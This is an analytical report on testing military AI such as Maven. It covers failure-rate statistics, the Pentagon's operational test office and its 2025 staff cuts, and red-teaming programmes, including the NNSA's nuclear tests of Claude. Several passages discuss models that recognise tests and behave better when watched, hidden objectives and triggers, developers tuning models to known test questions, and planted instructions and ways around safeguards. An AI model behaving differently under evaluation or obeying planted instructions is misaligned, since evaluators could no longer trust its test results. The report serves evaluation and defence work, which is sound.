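If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. At any higher rate, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

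Running 300 trials without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 such trials support a claim of below 0.1 percent. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but a small test can't show that. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass all 300 trials about 74 percent of the time.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much the military uses the system. At 5,000 targets a day, the capacity that Manson reported for Maven, a 1 percent failure rate means 50 failures a day and a 0.1 percent rate means five. If the system fails once during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluators need roughly 475 trials to support "below 1 percent". They cannot discard the failed run and start again with 300 new trials unless the developers have changed the system.

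The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If 300 images come from videos of only ten tanks, the evaluators may have closer to ten trials, which raises the bound to about 26 percent. It also assumes that the scorers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 trials with no recorded failures support a bound of about 2 percent instead of 1.

Testing under the wrong conditions is a worse problem, because running more of the same trials doesn't help. If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, 285 with desert images and 15 with snow, the overall result still supports a failure rate below 1 percent, but only for that mixture. For snow alone, the 15 trials support only a rate below 18 percent. If half of next winter's images contain snow, an overall failure rate of around 9 percent would be consistent with the test. If the test had included no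 snow images, it would give no upper limit on the failure rate in snow.

Testers of older equipment could fill some of these gaps by inference. If a gun fires properly at 0°C and at 40°C, it will probably fire at 20°C. The Defense Department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from one of its test offices, explains that machine learning lacks the theory that would justify this inference. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, so good results under two sets of conditions are weak evidence about the conditions in between.

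The best remedy is to choose trials that match the permitted use. In CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed that test conditions should be as close as possible to those of deployment. The Virginia Tech team used a tool that maps which pairs of conditions a data set covers and which are missing. Such a map would show an evaluator that a data set includes snow and night, but not snow at night. It can't show conditions that nobody thought to list, and an enemy will look for those.

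### Models that recognise a test, and operators who stop checking

Even well-chosen trials can mislead if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. A language model might notice clues such as invented place names, unusually tidy documents or a question that looks like an exam. If it then follows its instructions more carefully, 3,000 trials without a failure put a bound on its failure rate that may not hold in use. Goyal and colleagues cite models' growing awareness of evaluation as one reason to check whether audit evidence is genuine. No one seems to have published a measurement of this effect in a military system, so any estimate of its size there is a guess.

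Developers can produce a similar result even if the model cannot recognise tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Withholding the independent test set from developers protects against this, but not against a model that recognises tests in general.

A better defence against a model recognising tests is to make them hard to tell apart from real work. Evaluators could replay old missions with the original documents and message formats, or insert test cases into a live queue at a stage where they cannot lead to a strike. They could then compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use. This requires access to classified logs, which is one of the stronger practical arguments for cleared evaluation. Looking inside the model may also help. Goyal and colleagues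 cite an exercise in which researchers tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. The team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not.

The human operators are the other weak point, because people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, a habit researchers call automation bias. War on the Rocks argues that language models make this bias worse because they present fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. The officer who described repeatedly clicking "Accept" may have been approving correct labels, but he would probably have accepted some wrong ones just as quickly.

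How often operators catch the system's errors can matter more than the accuracy of the software. Suppose 5 percent of the system's recommendations are wrong. If operators catch nine in ten of these errors, 0.5 percent of all recommendations are errors that operators miss. If they catch two in ten, the figure is 4 percent, eight times as many.

The manual requires testers to assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers can plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the operators catch when working at the speed of a real campaign and after equally long hours. It would be better to do this during routine exercises, without announcing which days count, because operators behave differently when they know they are being tested. For example, an analyst will probably check every label if an evaluator is standing behind the chair.

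### Reporting, retesting and the planned test harness

A useful report gives the version of the system tested, its permitted use, the test conditions, the number of trials and every serious failure. Casper and colleagues add that readers need to know what access the auditors had, since a failure to find hidden triggers is weak evidence if they could only send the system queries.

The report starts to go out of date when the system is next updated. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero when the model changes, because the old trials tested a different model. In practice, evaluators rerun the old tests to check whether anything has become worse, which engineers call regression testing, and add new tests for whatever has changed. They also need fresh images, since developers gradually learn what is in an old set. Under the manual, the programme manager develops the criteria for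 retesting a system after it enters service. An independent evaluator would want to share that decision, because a manager could set the criteria so that few updates require retesting.

Repeating this process by hand for every update would be impractical. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's Silicon Valley office for commercial technology, asked companies to build an evaluation harness, which is shared software that feeds test cases to a model, records the answers and scores them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the project, MYSTIC DEPOT, is a joint effort with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies had until 24 March to respond, and there has been no sign of a contract since.

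The harness would connect to any vendor's model, run the tests, score them, produce reports and keep monitoring the results. It would work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection. The government also wants benchmarks designed to resist gaming, for unclassified, secret and top secret work. The software would attack models automatically with hostile prompts and simulate a failing network, a condition soldiers should expect in war.

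The plan calls for comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, including the operators' workload. The defence journalist Michael Peck quotes a requirement that evaluation assess whether teams of people and AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The public figures for Maven do not yet include this comparison.

Building the harness may be harder than the request implies. Freeman and colleagues had made a simple prototype by 2024. They found that a harness for models that sort inputs into categories was fairly straightforward software engineering, but one for language models needed more research. Their design did not separate a language model from the system around it, and many of the failures in Maven could come from that surrounding system.

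A harness, like the test range in NSPM-11, would not make its users independent. A cleared outsider would still have to bring difficult tests that the programme office had never seen. The request would at least replace vendors' benchmarks with the government's own criteria, which is an improvement.

### Testing and the 30-day deadline

Defense Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The test manual is department policy, so the board could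 presumably waive much of it.

The memorandum argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks. If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, the military spends each month of testing using the model that makes more mistakes. An enemy who adopts new models faster could also gain an advantage that testing would not make up for. But someone has to test the new model to know that it makes fewer mistakes, and the department's own measures for the policy are mostly about speed, usage and effect on the mission.

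The approvals needed for a classified test take far longer than a 30-day target allows. War on the Rocks reports that accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex systems. Authority to operate, the certificate that a system is secure enough for a government network, can take another 12 to 18 months. New evaluators may also wait most of a year for their clearances. Anyone who began these steps when a model was released would finish after newer models had replaced it.

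Most of this delay, however, comes from approving buildings, networks and people. The department can approve all three in advance and use them for one model after another. Running the tests adds very little delay. If a language model takes ten seconds to answer, one copy can work through 3,000 automated questions in a little over eight hours. If an operator needs five minutes for each case, 3,000 cases take 250 hours, or 25 hours each for ten operators. Preparing and grading the cases takes longer, but much of that work can also happen before the model arrives.

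This is the argument for continuous testing, which means keeping the room, the staff and the test data ready, running the standard tests on every new version, and still measuring the system's performance after soldiers start to use it. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Innovation Unit to help lead its proposed benchmarking hub, and the planned harness could supply the hub's equipment. Congress has also put into law continuous authorisation and a rule that lets one service accept another's approval, though War on the Rocks describes sharing approvals as largely aspirational.

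The January memorandum lets the Chief Digital and AI Office order the release of department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses one of the office's data requests has seven days to justify the refusal. If the office accepted independent testing as a valid purpose, evaluators could get realistic data in days.

Continuous testing can probably keep pace for vision models, where the scoring is well understood. It is less convincing for language models, because running tests faster can't make up for poor measures of answer quality. Some questions also take more than 30 days to answer, such as whether operators become careless after three months with a system that is nearly always right. The department could reasonably let a new language model summarise maintenance records on day 30 and keep it away from target lists until the longer trials are finished, but the 30-day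 target doesn't distinguish between those uses.

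## The Pentagon's own independent test office

Continuous testing needs permanent staff with clearances, secure rooms and access to the data. On paper, the Defense Department already has such an office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It has overseen operational tests of weapons for more than 40 years, and its history is evidence of how independent a tester can be inside the organisation it tests.

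### What Congress created

During the Vietnam War, the military gave American troops M16 rifles that it had not tested properly, and the rifles malfunctioned in combat. The Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun later failed tests. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 in response to such scandals, after a 91–5 Senate vote, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) recounts in a letter to Hegseth.

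Under section 139 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and "solely on the basis of fitness". The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and can give views directly to the Defense Secretary without anyone else's approval. The services must promptly report their operational test results to the director, who can also send observers to the tests. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 10, §139*, the director also has access to records, data and simulations, and must report to Congress by 31 January each year.

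According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, tests based only on simulations or documents don't count as operational tests, and contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests. Under these rules, a benchmark score from Palantir would not count as an operational test of Maven.

An older version of the law, quoted in CounselStack's *10 U.S.C. Chapter 307*, also barred a major weapon from going "beyond low-rate initial production" until it had completed its initial operational tests. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, says the law still requires DOT&E to assess a weapon's combat readiness before mass production. The director reports to the Secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works.

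### Where the independence ends

The production rule quoted above requires only that a weapon complete its tests, whatever the results. The law makes the director an adviser, so the department can buy a weapon that DOT&E has criticised. The department can also use a weapon before the tests are complete, but the director then has to report as soon as possible.

A weapon can go through many production lots before it reaches full production. In January 2023 the F-35 fighter still needed 64 simulated trials to finish its initial operational tests, while the programme was preparing to deliver aircraft from its fifteenth lot. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) also describes DOT&E's concern about Warp Core, a Palantir data service. The Air Force and the command that defends North America had put it into use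 without any operational testing. Software has no production line, so a rule about full production gives the office little control over it.

The director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it. This rule keeps the person who judges the finished weapon out of its design. With AI, the rule could also keep the director out of most testing, since units like the 18th Airborne Corps develop and test AI in the same exercises.

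The president can dismiss the office's director but has to give both houses of Congress the reasons. The office is weaker on money and staff. The military services run most of the tests, and each programme pays for its own. The law says the director should have enough staff, but in 2025 the Defense Secretary decided how many that was.

### What its findings change

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a set of combat goggles based on Microsoft's HoloLens, is one of the better public examples of a programme changing after DOT&E's findings. Soldiers tried version 1.0 in mid-2022, and those using their existing equipment consistently did better in simulated missions. Most of those who wore the goggles reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches or eyestrain, and they complained that they could not tell friend from foe.

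The Army and Microsoft then agreed on three versions of the goggles, with version 1.2 meant to fix the main faults. DOT&E's findings probably helped bring about the redesign, but the soldiers' complaints might have forced one anyway.

DOT&E's annual reports also show how often it reaches an unfavourable verdict on the systems it was able to assess. "Suitable" means roughly that a system is reliable, safe and usable enough to keep in service, and "survivable" means it can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

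| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal years 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The 2025 samples are too small to show a trend. Over the longer period, the office gave nearly half the systems it assessed less than a fully favourable verdict on effectiveness, so its approval has not been automatic.

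The office rarely blocks testing. In fiscal 2025 it rejected only one test plan and one master plan, both because they lacked the resources to check that the simulations were sound. It often attached conditions to its approvals, such as testing every intended capability or covering arctic and tropical environments.

### The annual report and its editions

If a report is classified or controlled, Section 139 requires the director to give Congress a version that is unclassified and free of "safeguarding or dissemination controls". DOT&E produced two editions of its fiscal 2021 annual report, a public one and one that only lawmakers and the department received. The restricted edition contained controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which officials may not release freely.

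Warren argued that officials would use the restriction to hide failures. Nickolas Guertin, then the director, said the second edition let him tell Congress and the department more. After consulting Congress, he returned to a single public edition in January 2023.

On 30 July 2026 the current director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of annual reports. The reports remain unclassified, but readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues after an FBI background check. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Officials also took the reports offline briefly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but still gave news organisations printed copies.

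The department's worry is reasonable, because AI can make scattered facts much easier to assemble. But foreign intelligence services have had years to download the old reports, so the restriction mostly affects new readers. The restriction is also incomplete, since POGO found on 17 August that anyone with the files' addresses could still open them on the same website.

The case for restricting future reports is stronger, but POGO cites a separate statute that requires the department to post reports to Congress on a public website. At her 2025 nomination hearing, Henninger had told Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible".

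### The reduction of May 2025

Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May 2025, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited DOT&E to 15 military personnel and 30 civilian positions, only one of which could be held by a senior executive. Civilians who lost their positions were to receive notice within seven days and go on paid leave. The senior executives went on leave immediately.

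Contracting officers also had seven days to end all contractor staff support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge until a permanent director took over.

The reason given in the memorandum was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. It gave expected savings of more than $300 million a year but did not list the functions or show how officials had calculated the savings.

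Estimates of the cut vary depending on which positions are counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the original staff at 94, including military personnel, which makes the cut about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised civilian positions instead. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that these fell by 76 percent, from 126 to 30, although only 106 of the original 126 were filled.

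The department has since restored some of the positions. The breakdown by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian positions in May 2025, so it probably leaves some out. The total fell to 30 in June 2025 and rose to 45 by January 2026. Between June and January, space and strategic warfare grew from three positions to nine, and cyber assessment from five to nine. Land warfare, which had 19 before the cut, had five in January.

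The loss of contractors cut off the office's access to its raw test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit research centre that managed the data, had its contract interrupted. GAO also found that the office had lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

Congress responded in section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties and to pay for support from research centres. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in August 2026 that GAO's audit showed the department was not meeting these requirements, and they asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. DOT&E is reviewing its staffing and workload.

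### The programmes it no longer oversees

DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes it oversees. In fiscal 2024 it added 25 systems and removed 26, leaving 265, according to its *Executive Summary*. On 30 September 2025 the list had 173. POGO reports that the list fell from 251 to 152 earlier in 2025, so the office may have put some systems back, or the totals may have been counted differently.

GAO attributes the removal of 90 programmes to cancellations, mergers and decisions that a programme no longer needed oversight. The loss of scrutiny is therefore smaller than the shorter list suggests, since cancelled weapons don't need testing. The Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* lists the GBU-57 bunker-busting bomb under "Released from Oversight". The Air Force dropped 14 of these bombs in combat in 2025, so ending oversight may have been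 sensible.

Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that DOT&E kept the Army's new XM7 rifle on its oversight list for live-fire testing, which uses real munitions to measure damage, but not for operational testing. The Army can still run its own operational tests, but Congress created DOT&E partly because leaving such tests to the Army had not worked for the M16.

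A programme can also avoid the office's oversight from the start. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the department build prototypes and field equipment quickly without the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid tests. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones, both of which matter for AI.

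### Duplication, speed and the critics

The services already have test agencies, so DOT&E adds another layer of review. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reported the department's claim that the cut would remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system". In a video covered by DefenseScoop, Hegseth said it would help troops "get what they need faster". Some evidence supports the department. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. DOT&E approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025, up from 65 the year before, though the number of reports it published fell from 47 to 43.

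But the cuts began nearly eight months into fiscal 2025, so those totals are little evidence of what the smaller office can do, and they don't measure how closely anyone read the plans. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know, and that this increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. Staff have an interest in getting their colleagues back, but they also know best what they no longer have time to check.

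POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* argues that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise, and questions how the office can meet its legal duties without them. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Military Times that it was "suspicious" to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in spending. The proposed 2027 defence budget is $1.5 trillion, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), and the promised savings are about 0.02 percent of that. The financial argument for the cuts is therefore weak unless the office was also delaying useful weapons.

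Warren and Norcross wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no justification for reorganising the test office and no analysis of the effects. They also cited a December 2025 GAO report, which found that involving testers early helps get weapons to users in time to be useful. The department's test policies often did not require this. With fewer experts, the office will find it harder to join programmes early, so the staff cut could slow some of them down.

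### What it has done on AI

DOT&E had started to build expertise in AI before the cut. In October 2023, its Chief Learning and Artificial Intelligence Officer, Kristen Alexander, presented its plans in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023). In December 2024, DOT&E issued the AI test manual and a general test policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (Department of Defense, 2024). The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. DOT&E approves any exceptions to the manual for systems on the oversight list, so taking a system off the list also removes that check.

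Several Pentagon offices issue guidance on AI, and much of it overlaps. The Department of Defense's developmental testers published their own *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Under the department's AI manual, the Chief Digital and AI Office leads policy on AI assurance, issues test methods and works with DOT&E on shared tools. It also defines how programmes can show that they follow the department's ethical principles for AI.

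Merging the guidance might save work, but the offices differ in their independence. The law separates DOT&E from the people who buy weapons. The Chief Digital and AI Office can help programme offices test well, but it owns Maven and so has a stake in Maven's test results.

DOT&E has published little about particular AI systems. In fiscal 2025 it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The contents list of its latest annual report has no entry for Maven or for any general-purpose model such as Claude. An entry on a larger system could cover its AI components, and a classified assessment might not appear in the list. But if DOT&E has assessed a general-purpose model, its AI manual did not cover that work.

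The annual report says that measuring the risks of AI systems will require more expertise in software and data analysis. It promises a study of the skills lost in recent cuts to the department's test workforce. DOT&E also plans to rewrite its policies and manuals and to use more data from contractors' tests. Using this data would save time, and contractors often have the most data. But it would also make DOT&E's judgement depend more on evidence from the companies selling the systems, unless its staff can check that evidence themselves.

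DOT&E already has the authority to examine Maven. Its criteria for the oversight list include strong interest from Congress or the department and importance to a critical combat mission, and Maven seems to meet both. Section 139 also lets the director designate a system as a major programme. The director could therefore ask for a proper operational test without a new law, but would need a secure room and staff who can test language models.

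## Red teams that attack military AI

A red team tries to make a system fail by attacking or misusing it as an enemy would, whereas an operational test estimates how often the system fails in the conditions soldiers are likely to meet. The 2021 commission recommended something similar to red teaming when it called for "aggressive stress testing". A few American programmes have since tried it, though the best publicly documented one attacked a commercial model rather than a weapon.

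### What an attack adds to a test

Passing an ordinary test shows only that a model works on images like the ones tested, and an enemy will deliberately look for ones that fool it. If one kind of camouflage fools the model every time, the enemy will soon put it on every tank, and soldiers will constantly run into a failure that rarely appeared in ordinary tests.

A red team's findings do not give a failure rate. A team may find fifty faults because the system is poor, or because the team is good and had plenty of time. A report of no faults is even harder to interpret unless the team states how long it tried. It makes sense for the red team to find a weakness first, and for ordinary testers to then measure how often it would matter.

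Even if a programme office doesn't choose a red team's members, it can weaken the team through the rules of engagement, which the two sides agree on before an attack. These rules define what the team may attack, by what methods and for how long. For example, the office could let the team send hostile images to a model but put the database of detections off limits. Some limits are necessary to keep the team from disrupting a live operation. An independent team needs someone outside the programme who can settle disputes over the rules. The team should also keep its own record of what it found, and retest the system after the developers report a fix.

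A red team may also have only one of the two sets of skills it needs. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes AI red teams, which attack models, and cyber red teams, which break into networks, as mostly separate communities with their own researchers and conferences. It cites a literature review in which no paper described a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. The AI red teams reported no scanning or vulnerability analysis, which intruders use to look for a way in. An enemy might need both sets of skills to slip a false report into the documents that Maven's language model processes.

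### The medical chatbot pilot

In autumn 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for a crowdsourced attack on language models that military doctors might use. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, ran it with the Defense Health Agency. According to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health care analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They compared how three popular models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots.

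The participants reported more than 800 findings of possible bias or vulnerability, about four each. This total doesn't show how often a model would harm a patient, or whether 800 is a lot. The participants' expertise probably mattered more than their number. A clinician can notice that a fluent summary has left out a drug allergy, which a computer scientist might well miss.

Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the department also planned to turn the pilot's results into repeatable test sets for evaluating later models.

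The exercise was less independent than the word "crowdsourced" suggests. Many of the participants came from the organisations that would use the chatbots, and the sponsoring office also promotes AI adoption. In December 2024, weeks before it announced the results, the office launched a unit to speed up AI delivery across the department. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot was "complementary" to that unit's efforts. The 800 findings may still be correct, but the sponsor had reasons to prefer problems it could fix over problems that would stop a purchase.

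### SABER and the NSA's centre

In 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a programme to attack AI on the battlefield. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, DARPA acknowledged in its notice that it knew of no existing arrangement for assessing the vulnerabilities of military AI already in service.

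Researchers had repeatedly fooled AI models, but mostly in laboratories. DARPA explains that researchers there control the data completely and can see the model's inner workings. An enemy usually has neither advantage, so an attack that works on a laboratory computer may fail against a moving vehicle in rain. Laboratory tests can also make a system look safer than it is, because an enemy may attack the equipment around the model instead.

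DARPA's SABER program aims to build a model red team and equip it with tools for attacking real systems. The solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers autonomous ground and air systems. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that tampering with the computing environment a model runs in counts as a valid attack. Allowing such attacks should bring together the skills of the two red-team communities.

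The same document limits SABER to discriminative AI, meaning models that sort or recognise things, such as Maven's vision models. Language models are out of scope. The medical pilot attacked language models, but not in combat roles, so neither programme covers a language model that ranks targets.

DARPA does not buy or operate the weapons that SABER's red team would attack, so SABER is more independent of programme offices than the medical pilot was of its sponsor. But DARPA is still part of the Defense Department. Its programmes also end after a few years, so the red team would need a permanent host organisation and a budget that the owners of the systems it attacks cannot cut.

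One candidate is the National Security Agency's (NSA) AI Security Center, which the agency set up in September 2023 and has since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA defines the centre's field as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The centre covers national security systems and the companies that supply the military. Its main advantage is intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying. NSA also planned guidance on model testing and red teaming, but the centre's page gives no results from attacks on military AI.

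A case from June 2026 shows how the public may learn about red-team results. Intelligence agencies and Anthropic had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in classified government computer systems, so the AI was the attacker rather than the target. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems* reports a milder account, which an unnamed official then gave the Associated Press. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment, so readers cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

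### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented classified red team works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after US nuclear weapons. It attacked Anthropic's Claude to find out whether the model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The tests show that an evaluation can be done even when each side holds secrets the other cannot see.

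The formal partnership began in February 2024, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report it publishes with a new model). The attacks began that April on an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

A company could not easily run these tests alone. Under a rule known as "born secret", information about nuclear weapons can be secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never worked for the government. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* applies this rule to AI. An Anthropic employee without a clearance could not look up the right answer to judge whether Claude's was dangerous, and if Claude's answer was right, it might itself be secret.

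The NNSA therefore kept the weapons knowledge and the detailed results, while Anthropic kept its users' conversations. Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and received only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the government's evaluations. This makes it hard for a developer to train a model to pass particular questions, but it also means that engineers have to fix faults they are not allowed to see.

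The NNSA did well by the measures of independence used for military testers, since Anthropic did not employ the red team or control its findings. But Anthropic gave the team access voluntarily and could presumably have withdrawn the model.

### A classifier built from a shareable list

After a year of attacks, the two sides built software, called a classifier, that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and described how the two sides had avoided exchanging secrets.

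The NNSA first wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It drew on what its red team had learned, but wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without handing over real users' conversations, the company used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

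In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. This implies that about 73 percent of the prompts were worrying, since the ones it missed made up 5.2 percent of the worrying prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts.

If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. By the rule for clean trials, no false alarms in 80 supports a false-alarm rate below about 4 percent, which is weaker than "zero false positives" sounds. The difference matters because threats are rare. Suppose that 100,000 innocent conversations and 100 dangerous ones touch on nuclear matters. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 1,000 false alarms alongside about 95 correct flags, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

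In use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified those conversations as harmless. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is a better test than an announced one, though Anthropic gave no count. At the time, the classifier covered only part of Claude's traffic.

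The published scores measure only how well the classifier works. Whether Claude could help someone build a bomb is still secret, as are the NNSA's questions and the results of its attacks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called the exercise security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*, she argues that a model's abilities depend on its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets.

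Her objection is serious but not conclusive. In 1976 the undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips showed how easy it was to design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and a model might also combine public facts into something dangerous. The NNSA's results would probably show who is right. Even a sentence on whether Claude helped more than a good library would be useful, and it might not reveal anything about weapons.

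On 27 February 2026, in a dispute unrelated to the partnership, the president ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson saying that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. It is unclear whether the tests continued. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes chemical and biological risks but no nuclear section, though that could just be a change in how the report is organised.

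### Staff, contractors and outsiders

A red team for military AI could recruit government staff, cleared contractors or people without clearances. The table compares what each group is likely to find.

| Red teamers | What they can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Faults in the real system with real data; weaknesses to attacks that intelligence agencies have seen enemies use | New attacks from outside government; faults that their own agency has come to accept |
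| Cleared contractors | Faults in the real system that need rare technical skills to expose | Anything outside the contract; problems that might upset a future customer |
| Uncleared outsiders with an unclassified copy | Faults in the underlying model; bias and misuse that specialists did not expect | Faults that come from secret data, instructions, connected networks or the operators |

Government staff can be good at red-teaming AI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and UK government red-teamers found ways around the company's safeguards before and after release, and that its engineers used the findings to strengthen those safeguards. But few people understand AI, network intrusion and weapons well, and agencies compete for those who do. The interagency taskforce TRAINS is one attempt to pool these experts.

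Contractors can fill the gaps quickly, but an office can also lose them quickly, as DOT&E did in 2025. A contractor that attacks a system for the office that bought it also has a reason to soften its criticism. It would be safer for DOT&E or another body outside the programme to hold the contract.

Outsiders without clearances need an unclassified copy of the system to attack. This could be the commercial version of a language model, with invented missions and documents in place of the real ones. The medical pilot used popular commercial models in this way, which let 200 people take part without exposing any military secrets. If the classified system uses the same weights as the copy, both will probably share any tendency to invent facts or obey planted instructions.

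A copy is a much poorer substitute when the fault comes from the data. If outsiders had attacked a copy of Maven's early model that was trained on public photographs of European roads, the copy might have recognised tanks in snow well, and the outsiders would have missed the real system's weakness at this task. A copy also cannot reproduce tired analysts who approve labels too quickly.

Outsiders could develop attacks on the copy, and cleared staff could rerun them on the real system. If 70 of 100 attacks also worked there, the red team might be able to publish that figure while keeping the details secret. The team would still need to explain why the other 30 failed, because the real system might have better defences or the copy might be inaccurate. Even if none of the attacks worked on the real system, it could still have faults that the copy lacks.

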